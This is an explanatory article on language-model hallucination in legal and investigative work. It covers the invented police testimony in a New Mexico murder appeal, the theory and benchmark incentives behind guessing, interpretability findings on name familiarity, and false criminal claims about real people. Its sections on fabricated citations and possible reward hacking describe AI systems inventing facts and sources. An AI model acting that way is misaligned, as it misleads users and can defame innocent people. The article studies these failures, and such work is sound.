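# Hallucination in investigative work with language models: invented people, relationships and findings, and how prompts and checks reduce them

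## What language models do in investigations and what they invent

Language models such as ChatGPT are programs that generate text. Police officers, lawyers, journalists, intelligence analysts and compliance staff (who check a firm's dealings against the law) use them to search records, connect people with companies and draft conclusions. The output sometimes includes a witness who does not exist or a family tie that nobody recorded, stated as confidently as everything else. The usual term for such an error is hallucination, which means output stated as fact that is false or that the available evidence does not support.

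In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court issued a written order holding a defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, in contempt over a brief that included testimony from police officers who had never existed. Aarons had filed the brief to appeal a client's murder conviction. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reported for Reuters that Aarons had used ChatGPT to summarise the trial. He gave it a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and presumed that it would produce "a bulletproof summary".

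Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) lists the errors the court found. The court called four of the witnesses, two of them police officers, "wholly fabricated". It separately listed three other people to whom the brief attributed false testimony, about threats from the defendant and about the shooter's clothing and appearance. The brief also misrepresented two of the court's own earlier decisions. Aarons admitted that he had not checked the facts or the law before signing. *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court* (Olaque, 2026) reports that he told the justices, "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings." The court ordered him to pay $5,000, referred him to the state's disciplinary board and struck all the briefing in the appeal, so a public defender had to start his client's briefing again.

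Dozens of lawyers have been sanctioned for briefs with invented case citations or misquoted law, and Scarcella judged that this brief appeared to go further because it contained invented witness testimony. Aarons had given ChatGPT the trial materials, but its summary still included details that were not in them. Neither Scarcella nor Bot Mutiny reports what he typed or how much of the transcript ChatGPT processed, so the false names may have filled gaps in an incomplete record or replaced real names in a complete one.

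### How a language model produces text

A language model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Software picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation. A report of several pages takes a few thousand steps. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training until the predictions fit a very large collection of text. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions.

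If a text ends with "The first to arrive was Officer", a surname is by far the most likely continuation, and many surnames would be plausible. The model will generate one of them without checking a staff list. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, treats false output as a natural result of predicting the next token, which can produce accurate text but also text that is inaccurate or contradicts itself.

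When a user types only a question, the model has only its parameters to work from. They preserve patterns and, for material that recurs often in the training text, some exact wording, but no dependable record of which document a fact came from. When the user also pastes in a transcript, its words become part of the text that the model is continuing, and the names in it become much more probable than other names. But the parameters still affect every step, so a surname typical of police reports can still appear where the transcript has a different one or none.

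Most investigative work uses supplied documents, because they give a reader something to check the answer against. The case file is the set of documents that the model receives and should keep to in its answer. Grounding means tying each claim to a passage in an identified source that supports it. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for relevant documents, and the model then answers from what the search returns.

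People disagree about how much the word "hallucination" should cover, and some object to the word itself. NIST prefers "confabulation", which it uses for both false content and output that diverges from what the user supplied. Damian Martínez, a federal magistrate judge in New Mexico, defined hallucination more narrowly in a ruling on six invented cases. Government Technology quotes him as saying that it occurs when an AI database "generates fake sources of information". That definition covers the four invented witnesses in Aarons's brief, but it does not easily cover the false words attributed to the other three people or the misrepresented precedents. The wider meaning suits investigations better, since false testimony can do as much damage when it is attributed to a real person as when the witness is invented.

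Some people who commented on NIST's guidance objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. They have a point, because hallucinating means perceiving something that is not there, and a model perceives nothing. It produces false sentences by the same procedure as true ones. But "confabulation" has the same problem, since it is the medical term for a memory disorder in which patients produce false memories without intending to deceive. "Hallucination" at least has the advantage that judges and lawyers already use it.

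### The stages of an investigation

An investigation has roughly five stages, though investigators often return to earlier ones. They identify the entities that matter to the case, such as people, organisations, places and accounts. They then gather documents, link the entities to one another, draw findings, and write the report. A language model asked to summarise a murder trial does nearly all of this in one step, without first producing a list of witnesses that someone could check.

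In a fictional case that illustrates the stages, a journalist is investigating payments by the Aldermouth town council and has four documents.

| Document | Contents |
|---|---|
| Company register entry | Tarn Freight Ltd. Date of incorporation: 3 February 2023. Sole director: Martin Pryce. |
| Email, 24 June 2024 | From Helen Pryce, procurement officer, Aldermouth Council, to the accounts team: "Please pay the Tarn Freight invoice this week. I have checked it against the delivery notes." |
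| Payment record, 27 June 2024 | Aldermouth Council to Tarn Freight Ltd, £48,200. Reference: INV 117 PRYCE. |
| News item, *Aldermouth Gazette*, 9 September 2024 | Councillor Owen Tate said that the council gave Tarn Freight its haulage work without inviting other bids, and called for an inquiry. The council declined to comment. |

The entities are easy to list: Helen Pryce, Martin Pryce, Owen Tate, the company and the council. The payment reference "PRYCE" is harder to match to a person, because it might mean the officer who checked the invoice or the director of the firm that sent it, and the file does not settle which. Deciding whether two mentions refer to the same person or organisation is called entity resolution.

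A relation is a link between two entities, which investigators often write as a triple of subject, type of link and object. The register entry supports (Martin Pryce, director of, Tarn Freight Ltd), and the payment record supports (Aldermouth Council, paid, Tarn Freight Ltd). Nothing in the four documents supports (Helen Pryce, sister of, Martin Pryce). But the shared surname makes that link plausible, so a journalist on deadline might assume it, and a language model might generate it because it continues text in plausible ways.

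A finding is a conclusion drawn from evidence, such as who did what or which law somebody broke. Helen Pryce's email shows directly that she asked the accounts team to pay the invoice. To find that she broke the council's rules on conflicts of interest, an investigator would need proof of a family tie or some other interest, the text of the rules, and evidence that she had failed to declare the interest. The file contains none of these.

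Mistakes made at one stage carry into later ones. If the sister triple gets into the journalist's notes, and the journalist then asks a model for findings from those notes, the model continues from text that already states the kinship. The writing stage adds its own risks, because editing can remove a short phrase such as "Tate said" that was the only sign that the sentence was an allegation.

### Fabrication, misgrounding and overreach

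A fabrication is a hallucination in which the person, document, event or legal case named does not exist. For example, a draft about Tarn Freight that quoted its "company secretary, Sandra Holt" would contain a fabrication if no such person existed. The familiar form is invented case law in court, but fabrications also appear elsewhere. A police report has cited a football match that never took place. In June 2026 Techdirt, a technology blog, listed five nonexistent people whom a single news site had quoted within two months as staff of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a real digital-rights group.

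Misgrounding means citing a real source for a claim that the source does not support. Suppose a draft reads "Helen Pryce approved the award of the haulage contract" and cites her email of 24 June. She did write that email, but it concerns the payment of one invoice, and nothing in the file shows who awarded the contract. A reader who checks only that the email is genuine will miss the error. Fabrication and misgrounding can easily occur together. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) describes a prosecutor's brief that contained both nonexistent cases and cases that did not match her arguments.

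Overreach is presenting an inference, an allegation or an opinion as an established fact. "The council gave Tarn Freight the work without inviting other bids" is overreach because the only support for it in the file is Tate's statement, which the council has neither confirmed nor denied. The source is real and concerns the right subject, and the draft's only error is stating the claim as fact.

One sentence can combine several of these errors. "Helen Pryce steered an uncontested contract to her brother" treats a shared surname as proof of kinship, states an allegation as fact, and adds an intention that no evidence supports. If it cited the payment record, it would also be misgrounded. Even if the journalist later found a birth certificate and messages that proved the sentence true, it would still have been a hallucination when the model produced it, because nothing available at the time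 supported it.

Checking an invented name mostly means looking it up. If Aarons had compared the names in his brief with a list of the people who testified, he would have caught the four fabricated witnesses in minutes. He would probably have missed the problem with the other three, since the court listed them separately, which suggests that they were real people with false words attributed to them. A name that is missing from the case file may also belong to a real person whom the documents don't mention. The check therefore shows only that the draft lacks support for the name, and it would take a wider search to establish that nobody has that name.

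Looking up names doesn't expose an invented link between two real people. Searches of the Aldermouth file for "Helen Pryce" and "Martin Pryce" both succeed. The checker has to find a passage that states the particular relation between them, in the right direction, and then confirm that the Pryce in the passage is the right one.

Even that may not be enough to catch an invented finding. Every name and link in the draft can be correct while the conclusion is still unsupported, and often no single passage could confirm it. Somebody has to set out what evidence the finding would require, compare this with what the file contains, and consider what else would explain the same documents. An officer who checks an invoice, asks for payment and sees the money go out three days later may be corrupt or may be doing her job, and the four documents fit both explanations.

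Precision and recall measure how well such a check performs. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that it flags. Aarons's brief attributed false testimony to seven people, so a check against the witness list that caught only the four invented people would have a recall of four-sevenths, or 57 per cent. If it also flagged one genuine witness whose name the transcription software had misspelt, four of its five flags would be right, a precision of 80 per cent. Raising one measure can lower the other. A checker that flagged every name in a brief would miss no errors, but its reader would spend most of their time checking genuine names.

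Checks of this kind come after the model has answered, but it would do better to hold back on some questions. If asked whether Helen and Martin Pryce are related, it should reply that the four documents do not settle the matter. Such a reply, or a plain refusal to answer, is called abstention. A model can instead give an answer and state how confident it is. Calibration is the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. About nine in ten of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives as 90 per cent certain should be correct. If a model put the Pryces' kinship at 90 per cent because they share a surname, and did the same for every similar pair, it would be well calibrated only if nine in ten of those pairs were related.

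## Why a model answers when it does not know

Language models can decline to answer, but they often answer questions on which they have no reliable information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's lead author, Adam Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in January, June and July, all of them wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

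The paper proves that pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, produces false statements even if everything in the text is true. Post-training, which turns the result into an assistant, could remove these false statements, but the paper argues that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. This argument is about incentives and is harder to test than the theorem about pretraining. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 with an added experiment.

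### From generating statements to classifying them

The proof starts from a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. A set of plausible statements consists of valid ones, V, and errors, E. Half of the test items come from V, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half come from E, drawn at random. A classifier must label each item valid or invalid.

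Any language model can serve as this classifier, because it assigns every statement a probability. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is how often the classifier gives a wrong label. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, and it is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

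The classifier labels an error valid only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The classifier can also label a valid statement invalid because the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model gives all the statements below the threshold, together, about as much probability as they have in the training text. The valid ones can account for little of this probability because each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

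The bound can be very close to the real error rate, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is one half. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model's real error rate is 364/365, also 99.7 per cent.

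A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and the theorem allows for this through δ, which compares how much probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold with how much the training text gives them. Such a model would put all its probability on a reply that is rare in the text, so its δ would be large and the bound would no longer imply any errors. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model that gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability overall could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities down or up.

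The theorem therefore implies that base models, the ones that pretraining produces, must make errors, but it does not settle what post-training can achieve. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of questions and answers with a calculator and having the system reply "I don't know" to everything else.

### Facts that the training text contains once

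The reduction is useful because researchers already understand why classifiers fail. Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn. Kalai and colleagues use the term "arbitrary" for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A base model can get these right reliably only if its training text contained them.

Nobody can list everything that a training text leaves out, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much is missing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species that she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is about 20 per cent. For a language model, the singleton rate is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*,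 had already linked this quantity to hallucination. The 2025 paper extends their result to models that receive questions and can abstain. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The term with N is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. So if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in a very large training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

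The facts seen once matter because they indicate how many others the text has missed. A model could memorise all the facts it has seen once. The paper describes an algorithm that does this and comes close to the lowest possible error rate for a calibrated model. It makes errors only on questions that the text never answered.

This is why obscure people and small firms are the worst case. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats it many times. The *Nature* version gives obituaries and the notes of town meetings as typical sources of facts that appear once. Tarn Freight's date of incorporation, for example, might appear only in a single register entry, and a training text that includes some such entries will lack many others. The bound is an average over questions distributed as they are in the training text. Investigators ask mostly about minor officials,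 witnesses and directors of small companies, so their questions should produce more errors than that average.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experimental test of the relationship. They trained very simple language models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film records that gave two actors, the title, director, genre and year. They varied how often the records repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose. The numbers varied so much between kinds of model that Miao and Kearns treat the relationship as qualitative. They also showed that deliberately making a model less calibrated, by repeating as little as 5 per cent of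 the training examples, could cut hallucination by up to 40 per cent. Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem they tested, reviewed the paper for the journal.

The singleton rate does not explain every invention. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues concede that the rate should be low for books and articles, since web pages, CVs and other publications repeat the same references, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. The same difficulty probably applies to court decisions, which later judgments cite repeatedly.

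Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer another explanation, based on limited memory. They treat memorising facts as a storage problem in which a model has to tell facts from non-facts. They prove that the most efficient use of its memory gives some non-facts high confidence, even with perfect data and optimal training. Abstaining or forgetting some facts would be less efficient. A model could therefore invent references even if its training text had listed every real one several times.

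### Calibration before and after post-training

The 2025 paper reprints two charts from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report that show the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs, and much less so afterwards. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the paper, Vempala said that post-training had reduced both hallucination and calibration. The theorem would predict a change in this direction, since a calibrated model has to make errors on facts it could not learn.

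The charts are only indirect evidence for the theorem, because they cover a choice between four letters, whereas δ concerns the probabilities of whole statements at a single threshold. A model that loses calibration also does not necessarily make fewer errors. It can become less calibrated by abstaining more often, which prevents errors, or by becoming more confident in its guesses, which does not. An investigator who sees "90 per cent certain" in a chatbot's answer should not assume that the chatbot is as well calibrated as its base model.

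### Why grading rewards a guess

Vempala sees no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce hallucination to zero. He and his co-authors blame its persistence largely on the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Most of these give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, uses the birthday example again. A guess of 10 September has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining earns nothing. Any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so a model built to maximise its score should never abstain.

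Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations, so abstaining may still score lower than guessing. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and which version of a model to release, so a preference for guessing can enter the model at many points.

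Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show that accuracy can be misleading. The *Nature* version reports that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if correct answers earned a point and wrong answers lost one, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

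The paper proposes a scoring rule with a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is c − (1−c) × t/(1−t), which is above zero only when c is greater than t. For example, a model that is 60 per cent confident that it can name the right suspect should answer only if t is below 0.6.

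| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong name | Expected score for naming the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 |

At a threshold of 0.9 the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading it should name the suspect, and it should still do so if its confidence were 5 per cent. (The 2025 preprint prints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

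Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in exams and in machine learning. Kalai and colleagues propose that the main benchmarks adopt such penalties and state them in each question, so that a model can adjust to them. Adding a few specialised hallucination tests would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

The *Nature* version reports a February 2026 test of this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also reports a test of a simple safeguard that asked a model each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. When the question did not mention scoring, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer looking at accuracy would have rejected it. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71 to 61 per cent. When the question stated a penalty of one point, the safeguard raised all four models' scores.

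Stating the penalty was not enough by itself. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Instructions could also increase errors. When the instructions in effect set no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini's error rate on SimpleQA rose from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent, while its accuracy rose by less than six percentage points.

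Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that the right one depends on how much harm an error would do. Naming the wrong suspect in a police report is much worse than getting the date of an invoice wrong. Their rule also does not allow for a hedged answer, such as "the payment reference may mean Martin Pryce", which may be the most useful answer a model can give from an ambiguous file.

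### Assumptions and objections

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. This makes the result stronger, because false statements in the text would probably add to the model's own. The singleton bound's other assumptions matter more in an investigation. It requires each question to have one right answer, picked at random and independently of the answers to other questions. Family ties and business links don't fit these assumptions. Two directors with the same rare surname and the same address are more likely to be related than two who share neither, so a model can guess such links better than chance.

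The main bound is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions. If the question is whether Helen and Martin Pryce are related, there is one right answer and one wrong one, so |V|/|E| equals 1 and the bound falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions. With two options, the error rate is at least that of the best classifier the same family of models could provide. A model that cannot tell related pairs from unrelated ones will therefore still often be wrong, but we cannot estimate how often by counting facts seen once.

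A model given a case file no longer has to recall the facts in it, so the singleton bound doesn't cover those facts. The bound remains relevant to questions the file doesn't answer. The incentive to guess also remains for those questions, just as Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a model's search finds nothing conclusive.

It is less certain whether grading causes models to fabricate. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine to open-weight models at different phases of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8 per cent in base models and 56.7 per cent after post-training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the effect differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two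 groups. Post-training therefore does not reduce every kind of hallucination, whatever its effect on hallucination in general.

These results fit the incentive argument, but Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting data, that post-training would increase fabrication most where fabrication was most tempting. That pattern did not appear. A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model asked for citations supplies them whether or not it has any. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward causes the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". Proof would require an experiment that changed only the reward during training.

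*Innovation* (2026) shows that, under some of the assumptions of Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem, the lower bound no longer guarantees any hallucination once the training text is large enough. This might suggest that more data could end hallucination, but the paper also proves a different bound without this weakness. Under that bound, a model that generates statements beyond its training data will hallucinate at a rate proportional to how often it generates them.

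Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. Under that assumption, a model would almost never produce a new statement that is correct, yet models do make discoveries. The researchers instead propose a "frontier" of statements that known facts make plausible but do not settle. If each is as likely to be true as false, a model that draws on the frontier will produce, on average, one hallucination for every discovery. In their experiments in materials science and genomics, models made more correct discoveries when their training data contained more facts that appeared only once. An investigator who asks a model for possible links between suspects is asking for statements from such a frontier, so some may be good leads and others will be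 false.

Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate, which grading then increases. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies algorithms that see examples from an unknown set and must generate correct members of it. For some collections of sets, an adversary who chooses the set and the order of the examples can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct member. OpenAI disputes claims that hallucination is inevitable, on the grounds that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

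Much of this disagreement is about what the model has to do. A system that abstains on everything outside a checked list need never hallucinate, but it would be useless for suggesting leads. A model that goes beyond its data will sometimes be wrong, and the proofs that hallucination is inevitable mostly concern such models. Abstention is a weaker answer to Guo and Li's result, because a model has to detect its uncertainty before it can abstain, and in their setting the model assigns high confidence to some non-facts.

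## How a model fills in details about a person it does not recognise

Some models have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar, and it affects whether they decline to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found this signal in three small open-weight models. By altering the signal in one model, they made that model decline to answer about a famous basketball player and invent facts about a player who does not exist.

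### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

While a model processes a text, it represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that its layers update in turn. Properties of the text, such as its sentiment, often correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Each vector mixes many directions, and a sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that separates them. It approximates a vector x as

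x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is one of many directions the autoencoder has learned, each a is the strength of that direction in this vector, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises every strength above zero, so only a few directions are active at a time. Researchers can work out what a direction represents by reading the texts in which it is active.

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the models for facts about each. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then looked for directions that were active for one group of names but not the other. The clearest were in the middle layers and separated the two groups for all four kinds of entity. The direction for unknown names was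 active for the invented player Wilson Brown, but also for "Michael Joordan". A misspelt name in a transcript may therefore register as unfamiliar even if the model has plenty of information about the person.

To test whether these directions affect answers, the researchers added a multiple of one of them to the model's vectors while it ran, a technique called steering. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, strengthening the unknown-name direction made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, although for Wilson Brown it was enough to turn a refusal into an invented answer. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

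The autoencoders had learned these directions from the base model, but the directions also changed how the chat version behaved. Post-training therefore seems to use a signal that pretraining already produced to teach a model to decline.

The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads are components that copy information from one position in the text to another, and some carry facts about an entity from its name to the place where the answer begins. These heads draw more on a familiar name than on an unfamiliar one. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made them draw less on the name, even when the entity was well known.

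A user cannot get at the signal simply by asking the model. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, its answers favoured "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering changed them only a little. They had more success inside the model, where they found another direction that was stronger before wrong answers than before right ones. If one wrong and one right answer were picked at random, the direction would be stronger before the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In ordinary text, this direction was active where something was undisclosed or unresolved, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

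In 2025 researchers traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Declining to answer appears to be the model's default, which a familiar name switches off. Signals that lead to a "can't answer" reply are active at the start of any exchange with a user. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, signals for familiar people suppress the "can't answer" signals and it answers "Basketball". Nothing suppresses them for Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise, and it replies that it has no definitive record of such a sportsman. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signals for familiar people, the model assigned Batkin a seemingly random sport. Without that intervention, it also completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" when the researchers removed the chat format.

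The default can fail because it depends partly on whether the name is familiar, and the model can recognise a name without having the fact requested. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. The signals for familiar people were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these signals far enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any suppression when asked the same question about a less well-known researcher.

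Slightly famous people may therefore be at more risk of invented details than complete strangers. A councillor who appears in a few dozen news items might be familiar enough to switch off the model's default of declining to answer, even though the training text mentions his business interests once or not at all. This is an extrapolation from one traced example, and the tracing was incomplete. Strengthening the signals for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions that did work were much stronger than naturally occurring activity. All the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

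### Which details a model invents most readily

Models often answer questions about a completely unfamiliar name instead of declining. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SyntHal, a test in which every subject is invented. It covers 15 relations, such as a person's father, a company's chief executive and the country of a landmark, with 200 subjects for each. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible real matches for only five of the 3,000 subjects, all superheroes. The right response is always to decline, so any specific answer counts as a hallucination.

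The researchers gave the questions to four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, under three instructions. The table shows the average share of questions that each model answered with made-up information.

| Model | "Answer with a single short phrase" | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" if it did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
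| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

An investigator who uses a model to fill in a form or spreadsheet is in effect asking for short answers, which produced the most inventions. The instruction in the last column seems to solve the problem, but SyntHal has no questions with a right answer, so the results don't show how many correct answers the instruction would prevent.

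Lu and colleagues mainly wanted to know why some relations produce more inventions than others. Their explanation concerns linearity. A relation is linear if one formula, the same for every subject, turns the model's vector for the subject, s, into something close to its vector for the object, o:

o ≈ Ws + b

To measure this, they fitted W and b on three-quarters of a set of real triples. On the remaining quarter they calculated

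linearity = average of [cos(predicted o, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the score shows how much closer the formula's result is to the right answer than the subject's own vector was. The score is 0.94 for the country of a landmark, 0.92 for the constellation of a star, 0.69 for a person's father and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

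The more linear a relation was, the more often the models invented an answer. The correlation across the 15 relations ranged from 0.58 for Llama to 0.84 for Mistral, and was also 0.58 for a much larger Mistral model with 123 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation gives the model a shortcut, because the formula leads from any name, even an invented one, to the region where countries or constellations lie, and so always produces a plausible answer. This shortcut doesn't work for finding a particular person's father, so the model is more likely to decline to answer.

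Lu and colleagues describe the evidence for this as suggestive because they did not intervene in the models to test it. A simpler explanation is that linear relations tend to have few possible answers, which makes guessing easy. They tried six ways of controlling for the range of answers. Linearity still made a statistically significant difference in five of them, but not when they controlled for the effective number of different answers (p = 0.09).

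If either explanation is right, a model should most readily add personal details that have only a few common values, such as a country or a sport. Readers are also least likely to question these details in a profile. Models should invent relatives and chief executives somewhat less readily, but the models tested invented those too. One model named Golan Vekstein as the chief executive of Dalete Systems, a company that does not exist.

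The kind of relation also affects how easily someone can catch the error. In a second experiment, the researchers asked the same models about real subjects and collected 13,960 answers that did not match the reference data. About 81 per cent were plausible, meaning that they named something real and of the right type, and this share was higher for the more linear relations. One model attributed the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting, to Nike, which a search would show is a real company. For less linear relations, the models more often named people who do not exist, such as a "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin.

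When the models gave an answer about a real subject, they were more often right if the relation was linear. The structure that helps a model give a real person's correct country may also let it give one for a person who doesn't exist.

### Real names and false records

In the most harmful errors, the model attributes a crime or a lawsuit to a real person or firm. Sometimes it confuses two subjects and gives one the other's record. In other cases, nobody has identified where the accusation came from.

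Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen of Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Vienna digital-rights group filed on his behalf, ChatGPT replied that he was serving Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years for murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and trying to kill the third. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap between two of them is close to the one in the story.

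The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out that it is still unclear how the reply came about. The true details may have come from the training text, or some may be lucky guesses, since Trondheim is a large city by Norwegian standards and many families have three children. The crime could also be a guess, because a text that names a private person and explains who they are is often a news report, and many such reports concern crimes. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these explanations the way researchers checked the open-weight models.

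The true details made the false ones more dangerous, because someone who knew Holmen slightly and recognised his town and family would have had a reason to believe the rest. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) quotes Holmen's fear that people think "there is no smoke without fire".

ChatGPT stopped producing the story after OpenAI updated it to search the web for questions about people. noyb still wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, because the false information may remain in its parameters. The group filed the complaint with Norway's data-protection authority in March 2025, and the Irish authority now leads the case. noyb listed the case as pending in November 2026, with no new entry since June 2025.

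Searching the web removes one source of false accusations but can introduce another. Google's AI Overviews are model-written summaries that appear above the search results and link to the pages they draw on. In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, found an Overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint against Google, calls this false and examines the four sources the Overview cited. One was the attorney general's 2022 announcement of a lawsuit that named ten parties in the solar business, but not Wolf River. Another was a radio station's report of the same lawsuit, which did not mention the company either. The other two were a newspaper article about hidden solar fees and a customer review, and according to the complaint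 neither referred to a lawsuit against Wolf River.

If the complaint is accurate, the lawsuit and the sources were real, but the Overview attached the lawsuit to the wrong company, which is both misgrounding and conflation. The model may have connected the pages because they shared a state, an industry and a type of grievance. A second Overview listed Wolf River among "solar lending companies", although it does not lend money, which suggests that the model applied the description of other defendants to Wolf River along with the accusation.

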